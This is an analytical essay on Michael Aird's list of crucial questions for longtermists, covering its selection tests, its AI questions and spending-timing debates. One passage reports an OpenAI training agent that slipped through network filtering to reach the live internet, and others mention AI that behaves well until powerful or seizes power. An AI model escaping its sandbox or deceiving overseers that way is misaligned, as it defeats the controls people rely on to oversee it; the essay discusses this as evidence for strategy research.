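# Michael Aird's "Crucial questions for longtermists"

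## What the list is for and how its questions were chosen

*Crucial questions for longtermists* is a structured list of open questions about how to improve the long-term future. Michael Aird published it on 29 July 2020 on the Effective Altruism Forum, which serves a movement of people who try to find out how to do the most good and then do it. Aird was then writing for Convergence Analysis, a group that researches strategies for reducing risks to civilisation. He addressed the list to longtermists, people who think improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. He assumes longtermism rather than arguing for it, and asks what someone who accepts it would need to know to choose well between, say, funding AI safety research today and investing the money for later.

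The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend a more demanding thesis, strong longtermism. In their abstract, reproduced in the forum post *Thoughts on “The Case for Strong Longtermism” (Greaves & MacAskill)*, they claim that decision-makers can often ignore shorter-run effects altogether. Aird's list does not depend on strong longtermism. He notes that most of the questions also matter to people who want to reduce existential risk for reasons unrelated to the distant future.

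An existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and existential risk is the risk of one. Extinction would count, and so would a permanent world dictatorship. Aird took these definitions from the philosopher Toby Ord and discussed them in *Existential risks are not just about humanity* (2020). In another explainer, Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, he distinguished existential catastrophe from extinction and from global catastrophes in general. The definition is open to dispute. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves surveys several candidates, which differ, for instance, over whether the loss is one of potential or of expected value.

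The word "crucial" comes from Nick Bostrom's idea of a crucial consideration, which he introduced in 2007, according to the EA Forum's entry *Crucial consideration*. Aird follows Effective Altruism Concepts' *The importance of crucial considerations* in defining it as a consideration likely to cause a major shift in one's view of which interventions or areas matter. One example is the realisation that AI might threaten humanity's survival. A crucial question is one whose answer *might* be a crucial consideration, though it might also change nobody's plans.

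He also borrows the idea of a crux, a belief that, if changed, would change a person's conclusion. Suppose one donor funds AI safety and another refuses because they expect companies to make AI safe anyway in order to sell it. If each donor would switch sides after changing their mind about whether companies will do this, the belief is a double crux. Aird's list includes almost exactly this question.

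### The problem and the intended uses

During the 2010s, a lot of money and talent moved into longtermism and existential risk reduction. Aird, writing for Convergence Analysis, asks how to direct such resources, why they went where they did, and whether people could understand and criticise the beliefs behind various strategies, including their own. Research had also grown, but it was scattered across articles, blogs, books, podcasts and videos. Writers used different terms for similar things and often did not make clear how their arguments fitted into a bigger picture. Newcomers had trouble catching up and forming an independent view.

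Aird hopes the list will help people think and talk about strategy, and he also means it to serve as a research agenda and an organised reading list. He groups the questions into topics and breaks each topic's top-level questions into narrower sub-questions whose answers feed into them. His own example starts from "leverage over the future", which is how much a given amount of work or money can affect the long-term future at a given time. How that leverage will change depends partly on how neglected longtermist causes will be, so neglectedness becomes a sub-question. Two people who disagree about how leverage will change can look through the sub-questions for the source of their disagreement. For the reading list, Aird linked Google documents of notes and references, which he meant to keep extending.

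Aird credits part of the list to ideas and earlier writings by Justin Shovelain and David Kristoffersson, who founded Convergence Analysis. In *State Space of X-Risk Trajectories* (February 2020), they made a complaint similar to his, that people use key concepts informally when they form strategies on existential risk. They proposed a formal and graphical language for possible futures and the paths between them. Aird instead wrote a list in ordinary English, which is much easier to read but much less precise.

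### Between values and tactics

Aird places the list on a diagram called the research spine of effective altruism, from *A case for strategy research* by Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson. Each level of the spine supplies what the next one needs. Values research is about what we should care about, and it produces a high-level goal, such as minimising existential risk. Strategy research is about how best to achieve that goal, for instance how to divide resources between risks given their size and timing. Tactics research is about how to carry out the plan, such as how to foster trust between the American and Chinese governments if the plan is to reduce competition over human-level AI. The next level is implementation.

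Rozendal and colleagues argue that people who skip strategy and go straight to tactics still have a strategy, but haven't examined it. Their example of an implicit strategy is "when something seems important, try to persuade influential people of that", which can do harm. They thought that people in the field at the time knew roughly what they wanted but not how to get it, and they named some open questions whose answers would reorder the field's priorities: how existential risk divides among its possible causes, when an AI takeoff would happen, and how likely civilisation is to recover from collapse. Aird's list includes questions closely related to each of these.

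Aird describes two other lists he could have written. One would cover broader questions about values, including population ethics, the moral status of animals, and the merits of global health work. The other would cover a single topic in more detail. He mostly sets morality aside, though he admits that some moral questions still matter once one accepts longtermism, such as how much weight to give suffering relative to happiness.

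At the other end, Aird leaves out questions so detailed that they would make the list unmanageable. On nuclear war, for example, he includes the likelihood of counterforce targeting (strikes on the enemy's military forces) versus countervalue targeting (strikes on its cities), but not which cities would be hit. This makes sense because burning cities would supply much of the smoke behind a nuclear winter, so the general pattern of targeting affects the size of the existential risk far more than the choice of particular cities does. Aird concedes "some arbitrariness" in such decisions.

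The list comes closest to the stage that Convergence Analysis' *Four components of strategy research*, which Aird co-wrote, calls "mapping the space". In this stage, researchers gather the options and consequences worth considering, before they combine options into strategies, model the effects and set priorities.

### The tests for inclusion

Within the strategy level, Aird's post for Convergence Analysis concentrates on questions of these kinds:

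- Different longtermists have different beliefs about the question, and those beliefs play an explicit role in their strategic views and choices.
- Some longtermists think that learning more about the question, or changing their beliefs, would change their strategic views and choices.
- Some longtermists appear not to have noticed the question at all, and noticing it might influence their strategic views and choices.

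Aird excludes anything on which longtermists agree, whether practically or by definition, and says that the remaining questions can be seen as revealing a double crux. This is slightly too simple, because a question can be a crux for one person, who would change course on learning more, without being a crux for anyone who disagrees with them, and a question people haven't noticed can't yet be a crux for them.

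Aird also kept an unpolished document of questions that were "maybe worth including somewhere", where he applied the tests. Including time discounting seemed pointless to him because longtermists, almost by definition, don't discount the future much. He thought population ethics mattered less once he had assumed longtermism, although he saw that it leads people who focus on suffering to different priorities. He had no record of a serious critic of AI risk clearly claiming that an AI would need hatred or malice to do catastrophic harm, though he suspected some believed it implicitly.

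Aird wrote "Does this affect anyone's decisions?" beside two headings. One was the hypothesis that we live in a computer simulation. The other was anthropics, the study of how our existence as observers skews our evidence.

The passages Aird copied under the question of whether we live in a simulation suggest that the answer could change what longtermists should do. MacAskill argues that the case for working on AI safety and existential risk is much weaker inside a simulation, because the future is then probably short, and because prolonging it may add no experiences if the simulators would run something else afterwards. Carl Shulman replies with made-up numbers. He supposes that people at history's most influential period can shape the lives of 10^60 future people, and that simulators replay the influential people's lives 10^50 times, with the replayed people unable to affect anything beyond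 their own lives. The simulated people would still have only a small minority of the total influence, so people should choose what to do as if they were not simulated. It's hard to think of a more crucial question if MacAskill is right, but if Shulman is right, longtermists can leave it open and act the same way.

Aird's query is about what longtermists in fact do, and isn't meant to settle which view is right. I think the most important feature of his tests is that they are partly claims about a group of people and what motivates them, which Aird had to judge largely by impression in 2020. A hugely important question could fail because nobody had yet acted on it, unless it passed the test for unnoticed questions.

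Humanity has survived natural risks such as asteroids and supervolcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years, so the chance that they wipe us out in any one century is presumably low. Aird thought this argument was important to many longtermists' views but doubted that they disagreed about it, which is a reason to leave it out. Yet some of them had never come across the argument and might, he wrote, be working on supervolcanoes as a result, which is a reason to include it. He wasn't sure where such questions belonged, and in the end he moved most of those about natural risks to a side document. That's reasonable for a research agenda but a real drawback for a reading list, because newcomers first need to learn what everybody else already agrees on.

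Aird had a different motive for omitting AI race dynamics. He called their likelihood and danger "definitely important", but added that he and Convergence might not want to draw attention to the subject because doing so could cause harm. He raised this only as a possibility, but the AI part of the list has no question about races. The caution seems overdone, since right below it he quotes the Centre for the Governance of AI's research agenda, which was already public and warns that a race could lead to "catastrophic corner-cutting".

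Other gaps came from the limits of Aird's knowledge. In the comments on *Crucial questions for longtermists*, a reader with a background in population biology pointed out that Aird's question about the smallest viable human population considered only genetic diversity, when random fluctuations and a damaged environment could endanger a small group of survivors much more. Aird replied that he had left those factors out because he hadn't thought of them, not because he had decided against them.

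### The objection about consciousness

In September 2020, Milan Griffes proposed that the list also include improving our understanding of consciousness and improving neuroimaging. He argued that without a solid theory of consciousness, views about what matters will keep relying on moral intuition, and disputes about them will be hard to resolve.

Aird agreed that both would be valuable, but worried that better neuroimaging might also help a totalitarian state. He had left out consciousness mainly because he had set values aside. But he acknowledged that the division between values and strategy was "somewhat arbitrary", and that consciousness is at least arguably an empirical question. He treated it as partly moral because we may care only about morally relevant kinds of consciousness, in which case our moral views determine which features we investigate. Griffes replied that he would still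 put both under strategy.

Aird's reply isn't quite enough, because his list already asks whether we will create sentient digital beings and whether their experiences would matter morally. No one can get far on the first question without some account of what makes a system sentient. Aird's own method puts narrower questions under the broader ones they help answer, so a question about what makes a system sentient belongs under that one. A year later, David Reinstein suggested adding sub-questions there about whether digital beings would have positive and negative experiences, and how we could know which were which. Neuroimaging is a tool, so it would fit more naturally among the possible ways of finding an answer.

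### Other ways of choosing questions

Lists of questions were common in 2020. In April of that year, Aird published a directory of them, which he last updated in December 2022. It includes *Crucial questions for longtermists* and dozens of other lists, on subjects from AI alignment to animal welfare. Aird included whatever collections he knew of, with no test of importance, and advised readers to pick one that suited their skills and ignore the rest.

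Holden Karnofsky, of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, chose much more narrowly in 2022. He wanted "important, actionable" questions, where even a well-argued best guess would let people use money and talent that had nowhere obvious to go. He chose eleven, nearly all directly about transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world would be comparable to or greater than that of the industrial revolution. One asks how hard alignment will be. If it will be very hard, funders could put large resources into persuading people and coordinating developers; if not, they could help the most careful developers move faster. Karnofsky selected questions by how much an answer would change what somebody does, regardless of whether longtermists disagree about them.

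Karnofsky also warned creative people against assuming that their best contribution is to hunt for new crucial considerations. As far as he could tell, effective altruists had found their big ones very early, and no revolutionary one had appeared in over a decade, although the people who found the originals were still around and looking. He thought the hunt was probably less valuable than working on some of the questions already identified. Max Daniel had made a similar point in the discussion below the article by Rozendal and colleagues: many more crucial considerations may exist, but this type of research had already found nearly all the ones it reliably could. Kristoffersson was more hopeful. The warning has limited force against Aird's list, because people were already debating most of its questions. It does apply to his search for questions that some longtermists had missed, but those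 are much easier to find than questions everyone had missed.

*The Crux List*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, covers only catastrophe from loss of control of artificial general intelligence. He includes a question if changing one's mind about it could plausibly alter one's estimate of how likely the catastrophe is, and if he is either very uncertain about it or has met strong disagreement with his view. These tests admit questions that Aird's would exclude, because an estimate can change a lot without anyone changing their plans. The list is very long. Mowshowitz writes that "There is no compact central disagreement," and he finds it informative that the list did not shrink to a few core questions.

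Mowshowitz also begins by asking what counts as a catastrophe, a question Aird declines to take up. Would it be one if humanity chose to die out slowly and pleasantly, or if humans kept highly intelligent AIs enslaved? Mowshowitz reports that when someone put twenty concrete scenarios to people on Twitter, they disagreed strongly about most of them. This disagreement is awkward for a list that treats the meaning of "existential catastrophe" as agreed. Two longtermists can both want to prevent an existential catastrophe and still disagree about which futures to prevent, so their strategies may differ because of a question Aird mostly set aside as moral.

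The most recent of these efforts, The Unjournal's *Forum Post Cruxes and Pivotal Questions Explorer*, is a searchable table of about 39 posts from the Effective Altruism Forum and its sister site LessWrong, dated April 2024 to April 2026, in which authors state a crux or say what would change their minds. The Unjournal, which organises public evaluation of research, selected posts for their fit with rigorous academic work, which favours questions a study could address over questions that matter most. But the posts provide direct evidence of what would change their authors' minds, whereas Aird had to rely on his impressions for claims of this kind. The evidence is thin so far. The Unjournal put one to two hours of AI-assisted work into the table and describes its coverage as patchy, with a tilt towards AI safety, AI welfare and the choice between causes.

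## The tree of questions and its branch on AI

Aird arranged the questions as a tree. The version he published for Convergence Analysis has eighteen topics in four groups. Nearly every topic splits into top-level questions, and many of those split again, sometimes twice.

| Group | Topics |
|---|---|
| Big-picture questions | reducing existential risk; improving the future in other ways; unnoticed or unforeseen risks and causes; timing of work and donations; forecasting; communication and movement-building; the comparative advantage of longtermists |
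| Emerging technologies | AI; biotechnology and biological risks; nanotechnology; interactions between emerging technologies |
| Other specific existential risks | nuclear weapons; climate change; totalitarianism and dystopias |
| Non-specific risks, risk factors and security factors | global catastrophes and collapse; war; institutions and decision-making; existential security and the Long Reflection |

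A risk factor makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one itself, and a security factor makes one less likely. A war between great powers, for example, might be a risk factor. Existential security would be a lasting state of low existential risk. The Long Reflection is a proposed period in which humanity, once safe, works out what it wants from the future before doing anything irreversible.

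Nuclear weapons make a good example of the splitting. Aird has one top-level question there, how high the existential risk is, with three sub-questions: how likely various types of nuclear war are, how likely each severity of nuclear winter is given a certain war, and what each severity would do. If $w$ is a type of war and $s$ a severity of nuclear winter, the answers combine into one estimate:

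$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = \sum_{w,s} P(w)\,P(s \mid w)\,P(\text{catastrophe} \mid s)$$

The estimate will be too low if a nuclear war could ruin the future without a nuclear winter, for instance by wrecking political institutions.

Most topics don't divide this neatly. Two of them, institutions and interactions between technologies, have no questions under them. The nuclear topic is supposed to cover both the size of the risk and the best approaches, but Aird wrote no question about approaches.

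### The questions about AI

Aird's list has 28 questions on AI, counting every level, and no more than 16 on any other topic. The AI questions fall under six top-level questions. He doesn't state in the list what each answer would change, but readers can usually work it out.

Aird first asks whether humanity can, and is likely to, build transformative AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can. Someone who answered no would move their money to preventing pandemics or nuclear war. That answer is much harder to defend now than in 2020. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes that AI is overtaking people in one domain after another.

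The next question is what form transformative AI will take. Aird contrasts AGI agents, which pursue their own goals or goals people give them, with comprehensive AI services. The latter is Eric Drexler's picture of many specialised systems that together do what a general one would. If transformative AI will take the form of agents, it makes sense to fund research on what goals they will have and whether people can shut them down. With services, more of the danger would come from the people using them and from how the systems interact.

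The question of AI timelines has six sub-questions. Aird separates how hard various developments are from how much effort will go into them, which is useful because the difficulty is fixed but governments can change the effort. Limits on chips or funding could delay AI a lot if progress depends mainly on spending, but much less if it depends on an idea nobody has had yet.

He also asks whether AI will improve in sudden jumps, and considers the periods before and after human-level AI separately. A jump on the way to human level would leave researchers without slightly weaker systems to practise on, so they would have to do more of the safety work in advance. A jump beyond human level would give governments little time to react and might give one developer a lead that nobody could close, in which case it would matter a great deal which developer got there first.

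One possible cause of a jump in AI progress is a hardware overhang, meaning that more computing power exists than current AI systems can use well. Whoever finds a better algorithm can then immediately run it on a huge scale. This matters for proposals to pause AI training, because if companies keep buying chips during the pause, progress may jump when it ends.

Aird then asks how much depends on individual insights and "lumpy" developments. If a few insights matter most, a small group could pull ahead unnoticed, and people who want to monitor AI should watch researchers as well as data centres. The last two sub-questions on timelines are whether past trends will continue and whether we will know in advance that transformative AI is coming soon. A donor who expects a clear warning has more reason to keep money in reserve.

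The question of how much longtermists should prioritise AI bears most directly on the choice between AI and other causes. The answer depends partly on the size of the existential risk and the difficulty of AI safety. Extra help would make little difference if the problem is easy enough to be solved anyway or nearly impossible, so the case for funding technical research is strongest somewhere in between. If safety is extremely hard, trying to slow AI down looks better. Aird suggests estimating the difficulty from how hard solvable technical problems usually turn out to be and from failures so far, though those failures are weak evidence if few people have tried.

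Aird also asks whether people will handle AI safety and governance adequately without longtermist intervention. One sub-question is the double crux about whether companies will make AI safe in order to sell it. If a donor thinks companies will do this, the donor can leave ordinary reliability to them and fund work on problems that don't hurt sales, such as an AI that behaves well only until it is powerful enough to stop doing so.

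The remaining sub-questions on priority concern outcomes other than extinction. AI might pose suffering risks (risks of suffering on a vast scale) and might be their most likely source. If so, people who care most about preventing suffering could put AI first even if they thought extinction unlikely, and they would favour work on the very worst outcomes. Aird also includes lasting changes, for better or worse, that fall short of an existential catastrophe. If AI is likely to cause these, it deserves attention even from longtermists who consider the existential risk small.

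Aird asks only what forms an AI catastrophe might take and how likely each is. This is too little detail, because the answer affects nearly every choice within AI work. Research on controlling AI systems would help against a system that tries to seize power, but it would do little against a terrorist who uses an obedient AI to help design a pathogen.

The final top-level question is how best to reduce the risk or increase the benefits. Aird asks which types of governance, strategy and policy work matter most. The answer affects whether a donor should pay for policy staff or for technical researchers. He also asks how valuable work on near-term or less extreme problems with AI is from a longtermist perspective. If the methods and laws developed for today's systems also work for much more capable ones, longtermists can support a lot of work that other people already want done.

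Aird then asks how work on AI risk could backfire, above all by speeding up AI. Anthropic is a good test case. Amodei describes its strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company shows that responsible practices are possible and competition pushes others to copy them. He says that when recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for a particular practice, those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. But he concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also accelerates the field. Aird also asks whether acceleration would raise existential risk overall. A longtermist could reasonably join such a company if the answer is no, or if the gain in safety outweighs the harm from speed.

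### From clearer evidence to priorities

Aird asks whether, if AI is quite risky, clearer evidence of the risk would appear in future, and whether that evidence would lead to better behaviour on safety and governance. As the indentation in Aird's draft shows, the answers help settle whether others will handle AI adequately without longtermists, which in turn helps settle how much longtermists should prioritise AI.

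If dangerous AI gave clear signs well before a catastrophe, and companies and governments acted on them, many people with no interest in the distant future would work on the problem. Extra longtermist money would then achieve less, and some of it should go elsewhere. If there were no warning, or if competition stopped companies from heeding it, longtermists would need to do the work early and largely by themselves.

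In September 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was training an AI agent on a search task with an offline copy of the web. On 20 September the agent found a gap in the network filtering and reached a public chatbot service on the live internet, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026). OpenAI admitted that its safety case, the argument that the training was safe, had assumed the model couldn't get online. It stopped the run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the fix and tested the system for further weaknesses. It resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

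OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes how the company had already slowed down once that year, when it paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on models meant for release. The company used the time to strengthen its research environments and monitoring, and kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones.

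On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. In the passage StanislavKrym posted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei says the company mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He adds that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one prompted the delay.

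OpenAI's pause is some evidence that the answer to Aird's question is yes, because the company paused in response to a failure far short of catastrophe. Its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, say the pause put the company at a real competitive disadvantage, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese news report based on TechCrunch's coverage.

The incident is weaker evidence about how dangerous AI is. An agent that simply takes any available route to finish a search task could have done the same thing as an agent with plans of its own. OpenAI's controls failed in either case, but someone who thought an AI catastrophe very unlikely could blame a faulty filter.

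Anthropic's delay supports the link between evidence and behaviour less directly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei explains that he became convinced over a few months that companies must slow the growth of AI capabilities, partly because AI had been advancing so fast since about the summer. So he was reacting to the speed of progress, and he was not a sceptic beforehand, having worked on AI risk since 2016.

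A few weeks' delay may also be far too short. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests that a company thinks it can delay very little on its own. He rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. Instead, he proposes legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves.

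凤凰网 reports that Altman and Brockman want shared safety standards so that cautious companies don't lose out. OpenAI has also said it will advocate international ways of deciding when development should slow or stop. Companies can favour regulation for selfish reasons, such as burdening smaller rivals. But if Altman and Brockman are right that caution puts a company at a disadvantage, we shouldn't expect companies to be cautious enough without rules.

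Outsiders also have trouble checking whether a delay is real. In the comments on StanislavKrym's post, one reader wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have moved its computing power to later stages of training anyway. Another thought an employee would expose a fake pause because it would be so egregious.

The condition "without longtermist intervention" is the hardest part of Aird's question to test. Longtermists have funded and worked on AI safety since the 2010s, and Anthropic's founders set out to reduce AI risk from the beginning. Nobody can observe what AI companies would have done without these people's involvement.

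Even a confident answer might not make AI a lower priority. Responsive companies need less outside help, but that help is also more effective, because a researcher who finds a flaw in a safety case has more influence over a company that is willing to stop training. The pauses are a modest reason to expect companies to act on clear evidence, but they hardly justify longtermists moving away from AI.

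### Beliefs that belong on several branches

Several of Aird's questions about AI are outside the AI branch. He put those on digital sentience with his questions about how good the future might be, including one about whether we might create sentient beings by accident. If we might, that would be a reason to study sentience before building more capable systems.

Aird puts AI for police and military purposes under totalitarianism, and asks whether these uses would make a lasting dictatorship more likely and whether they would reduce other risks. These placements make sense, but they separate considerations that somebody has to weigh together. For example, a government that uses AI to watch its citizens might catch a terrorist with a pathogen, but it might also become impossible to remove.

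Aird met the same problem when Milan Griffes suggested adding consciousness and neuroimaging. He went back through the list and found several related questions but no single obvious place for the topics. Besides the totalitarian danger already raised, Aird thought better neuroimaging could help reduce risks from malevolent people.

In a tree, each question feeds into only one question above it, but a single belief can affect the answers to many questions. Someone who expects AI to arrive abruptly will probably also expect less warning, harder safety problems and a weaker response from governments. If they count these as independent reasons for concern, their estimates will be wrong.

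Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI is equally likely to arrive abruptly or gradually. If it arrives abruptly, there is a 90% chance of no clear warning and a 90% chance that researchers can't solve safety in time. If it arrives gradually, each chance is 10%. The two problems are independent in each case. Someone who considers the questions separately will give each problem a 50% chance and multiply to get a 25% chance of both. The correct figure is $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.1$, or 41%.

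This also matters for finding cruxes. Two people might disagree about six questions in the AI branch and conclude that their views are far apart, when all six disagreements stem from one about how abruptly AI will arrive.

Aird knew the tree was incomplete in this way. Convergence Analysis' post lists as future work a discussion of how beliefs about the questions do and should relate to one another, perhaps as a visual map. Aird also hoped for formal models in which readers could enter their own beliefs and see what followed. A network of this kind would let one belief affect many conclusions, but with this many questions it would be much harder to read than a list.

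### The minimum viable population

A set of sub-questions can look complete when it isn't. One example is Aird's question about the smallest viable human population, to which the biologist Mike McLaren posted an objection under the Convergence Analysis list in September 2020. The only factor in the question is genetic diversity, which matters because small populations inbreed, accumulate harmful mutations, and have less variation to help them adapt. In theory, a population below a certain size declines until it dies out.

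McLaren imagined a catastrophe that leaves 10,000 survivors, scattered across the world in about 100 groups of 100. Their numbers might hold steady or slowly fall until some chance event killed them all, or they might grow until they were safe. He thought poor environmental conditions, lost cultural knowledge and a lack of goods and technology were more likely to cause extinction than genetic problems.

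He also thought the usual genetic calculation fits such a case badly. It assumes that a population's genetic variation has settled at a constant level, but people who had just survived a crash would still carry much of the variation of the billions before them. Although each group would lose some of it over time, different groups would keep different variants, and a little migration could spread these around again.

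Aird replied that he had suspected genetics wasn't among the most important factors, and had included it mainly because he had seen it in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. He pointed out that he had a separate question about the population needed for economic specialisation and technological development. McLaren answered that this still left out much of what conservation biologists study, such as habitat fragmentation. Aird agreed and admitted that he knew very little about these biologists' frameworks.

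Because of the omission, a reader who learned that a fairly small group has enough genetic diversity might conclude that humanity would probably recover from a collapse, and so do too little to prevent catastrophes that leave some people alive. Aird had limited knowledge of most of the subjects on the list, so he expected similar gaps in other fields and invited people to point them out.

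## Using the questions to decide when to act

Aird worked through one branch of the tree at length in *Crucial questions about optimal timing of work and donations*, published on 14 August 2020, again for Convergence Analysis. It covers whether longtermists should use their money and labour now or keep them for later. He contrasts direct work, which addresses a problem now, with punting, which passes resources to later people or to one's later self. A donor who funds pandemic preparedness this year supports direct work, while one who invests the money or uses it to recruit more longtermists is punting.

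The post has four top-level questions. Aird explains which way various beliefs would shift a decision, other things being equal, and mostly leaves out Convergence's own answers.

### What favours acting now and what favours waiting

Aird spends the most time on how leverage over the future will change. Unusually high leverage now favours direct work, while higher leverage later favours punting. The length of the wait matters too. Someone who expects the best time to come in a few decades might act much like someone who thinks it is now, for instance by supporting AI alignment research on current systems. Someone who expects it in a century won't live to see it, so they might set up a foundation. Someone who thinks it is probably millennia away, but might be now, could reasonably act as if it were now, because nobody can plan over millennia.

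Leverage depends partly on windows of opportunity. Donors should wait or work on something else if nobody can do much about a problem yet, and hurry if the chance to influence it will soon pass. Aird quotes an argument that the European Union's first AI law would shape all the later ones, so people worried about AGI needed to be involved already. He adds in a footnote that a deadline can also be too close to be worth planning for. For example, it may not make sense to prioritise alignment strategies designed for extremely short AI timelines, since they would have little chance of working.

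Leverage will also rise if people learn what to do with their money. Aird borrows Sjir Hoeijmakers's distinction between exogenous learning, which happens whatever the donor does, and endogenous learning, which happens because the donor funds research or tries something out. Exogenous learning, as when other scientists finish an experiment, favours waiting, while endogenous learning favours acting soon. If every longtermist donor waited for better research on existential risk, much of that research would never happen.

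The next top-level question is how effectively we can punt. High investment returns favour waiting. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a later paper by William MacAskill, a dollar that grows by 5% a year becomes $17,000 in 200 years. But a government might seize the money, or the people who control it might come to want something else, which Aird calls value drift. In a comment, he also worried that punting may fail when it would help most, because a global catastrophe could make longtermist money especially valuable and also wipe out the fund.

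Aird's third question is which direct work has compounding benefits. Research on a specific alignment problem might attract talent and funding to the field, and give later researchers something to build on. Such benefits favour acting now, though research that looks premature could deter people.

The last question is how steeply the returns to direct work diminish within a given period. If the first $100 million a year spent on preventing severe pandemics does far more good than the next $100 million, donors should spread their spending over many years. Steeply diminishing returns favour giving now if few others are doing so, but favour saving if longtermist causes will be more neglected later.

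### Would anyone recognise a pivotal time?

Much of the disagreement about leverage goes back to MacAskill's *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019). He argues that now is very unlikely to be the time when a longtermist would most want an extra unit of resources to go to direct work. If we expect about a million more centuries, the prior chance that this one is the most influential is one in a million. Counting only the first tenth of that span raises the chance to one in 100,000.

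Evidence could overcome such a prior, but MacAskill doubts that we have enough. He supposes that people at the most influential time would certainly see signs of it, and that people at any other time would have a 1% chance of seeing equally convincing signs. Seeing such signs would then multiply the odds by 100, raising them from one in 100,000 to only about one in 1,000.

Toby Ord replied that the argument depends mostly on its prior, and that the prior is wrong. Extinction, or a permanent lock-in of some set of values, can't happen in a later century if it has already happened in an earlier one, so early centuries should get more weight. Ord uses Laplace's rule of succession, which gives an event that hasn't happened in $n$ periods a $1/(n+2)$ chance of happening in the next one. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for this century is about 1 in 2,000. Ord prefers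 to count lives instead of years, and since about a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, he gets about 5%.

MacAskill objected that the first human, using the same rule, would have given themselves a 50% chance of being the strongest person ever, even knowing that billions would follow. He also pointed out that he and Ord were estimating different things, because a decisive event might occur this century without anyone being able to influence it. Ord answered that MacAskill's prior implausibly implies that extinction in the next century is almost impossible. Ord's argument seems stronger for catastrophes, though MacAskill's point about influence still matters to a donor. In *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) also criticises MacAskill's arguments and finds his definition of influence ambiguous.

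MacAskill's own estimate was between 0.1% and 1%, which he said "feels very made-up and very unstable". He thought it plausible that even at 0.1%, longtermists should put significant resources into the present, so a large disagreement about the number may affect only how they divide their money between the present and the future.

Saving for a pivotal time works only if later people can tell when they are living in one, and Gregory Lewis doubted that they ever will. If the evidence is always weak, savers who wait for proof will never spend. He suggested spending heavily whenever there is some indication that the time has come, even though most of these indications will probably be wrong. Suppose the prior chance that this decade is pivotal is one in a million, but the evidence suggests a 1% chance. Perhaps longtermists should then drop everything to act now, provided they don't expect the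 chance to look that high again for a thousand years.

MacAskill agreed that this follows from the numbers but found the numbers hard to believe. He couldn't picture a realistic situation in which the chance was 1% this decade and he was confident that it would be much lower in each of the next 99 decades. He could also imagine evidence that would make him highly confident of living at the pivotal time, so he thought Lewis's pessimism about later people was premature.

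Whether to save or spend depends on whether stronger evidence of a pivotal decade will come later. If savers will eventually reach a decade with a 20% chance of being pivotal, a dollar will do twenty times as much expected good then as in Lewis's decade, which has a 1% chance, even before interest. If the chance will never exceed 1%, they should spend now. Lewis added a consideration that favours acting early in either case. If the risk of extinction is 1% this century and 10% in the next, the next century matters more, but nobody will be there to work on it unless humanity survives this one.

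### Turning beliefs into a spending rate

Aird suggested in his post that effective altruists now gave punting roughly the right weight. Michael Dickens, who had just written an essay on how philanthropists should discount the future, replied that this was at most true of what they said, not of what they did. He said Open Philanthropy was spending around 3% of its money a year, whereas a paper by the economist Philip Trammell suggested an optimum of about 0.5%, or less if other donors were spending too fast. Trammell's *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020) analyses the case where a patient donor shares a cause with funders who care more about the present.

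Dickens then added that the risks of holding money justify a rate above 0.5%. As he explains in *Reverse engineering the philanthropic discount rate*, donors should discount by the chance that their resources become worthless, which could happen through an existential catastrophe, expropriation or value drift. The first three rows below give his best guesses for the annual chances. The last row changes the chance of catastrophe to 2%, purely as an illustration.

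| | Institution | Individual |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Expropriation | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Value drift | 0.5% | 5% |
| **Share to spend each year** | **1.5%** | **6%** |
| Share to spend if the chance of catastrophe is 2% | 3% | 7.5% |

On Dickens's figures, Open Philanthropy was spending twice as fast as it should, but its rate would have been exactly right if the chance of catastrophe were 2%. Two advisers who disagreed only about that chance could therefore give different advice about how fast to spend.

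A constant risk of 2% a year is hard to believe, since it implies an 87% chance of catastrophe within a century. Even Dickens's 0.5% implies 39%. More plausibly, the risk is high for a while and then falls. If it stayed at 2% for 30 years and then dropped to 0.5%, the same reasoning would give a rate of about 2.1% today.

Adding up the risks gives the right answer only under an assumption about Aird's fourth question, how steeply returns diminish. In the standard economic model of saving, the best share to spend each year is

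$$s = \frac{d + (\eta - 1)\,r}{\eta}$$

where $d$ is the annual chance that the money becomes worthless, $r$ is the return on investments and $\eta$ measures how steeply returns to spending diminish. Dickens's sum is the case $\eta = 1$, in which every doubling of spending does the same amount of extra good. If each doubling does only half as much extra good as the one before, $\eta$ is 2. With a 5% return and Dickens's 1.5%, an institution should then spend 3.25% a year, so Open Philanthropy was being slightly too patient. This second crux reverses the advice without anyone changing their mind about catastrophe.

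The calculation also leaves out the possibility that spending could prevent a catastrophe, which may be a longtermist's main reason to spend. It counts a catastrophe only as something that makes savings worthless. Someone who thinks we have an unusually good opportunity to reduce existential risk now should spend faster than the table suggests.

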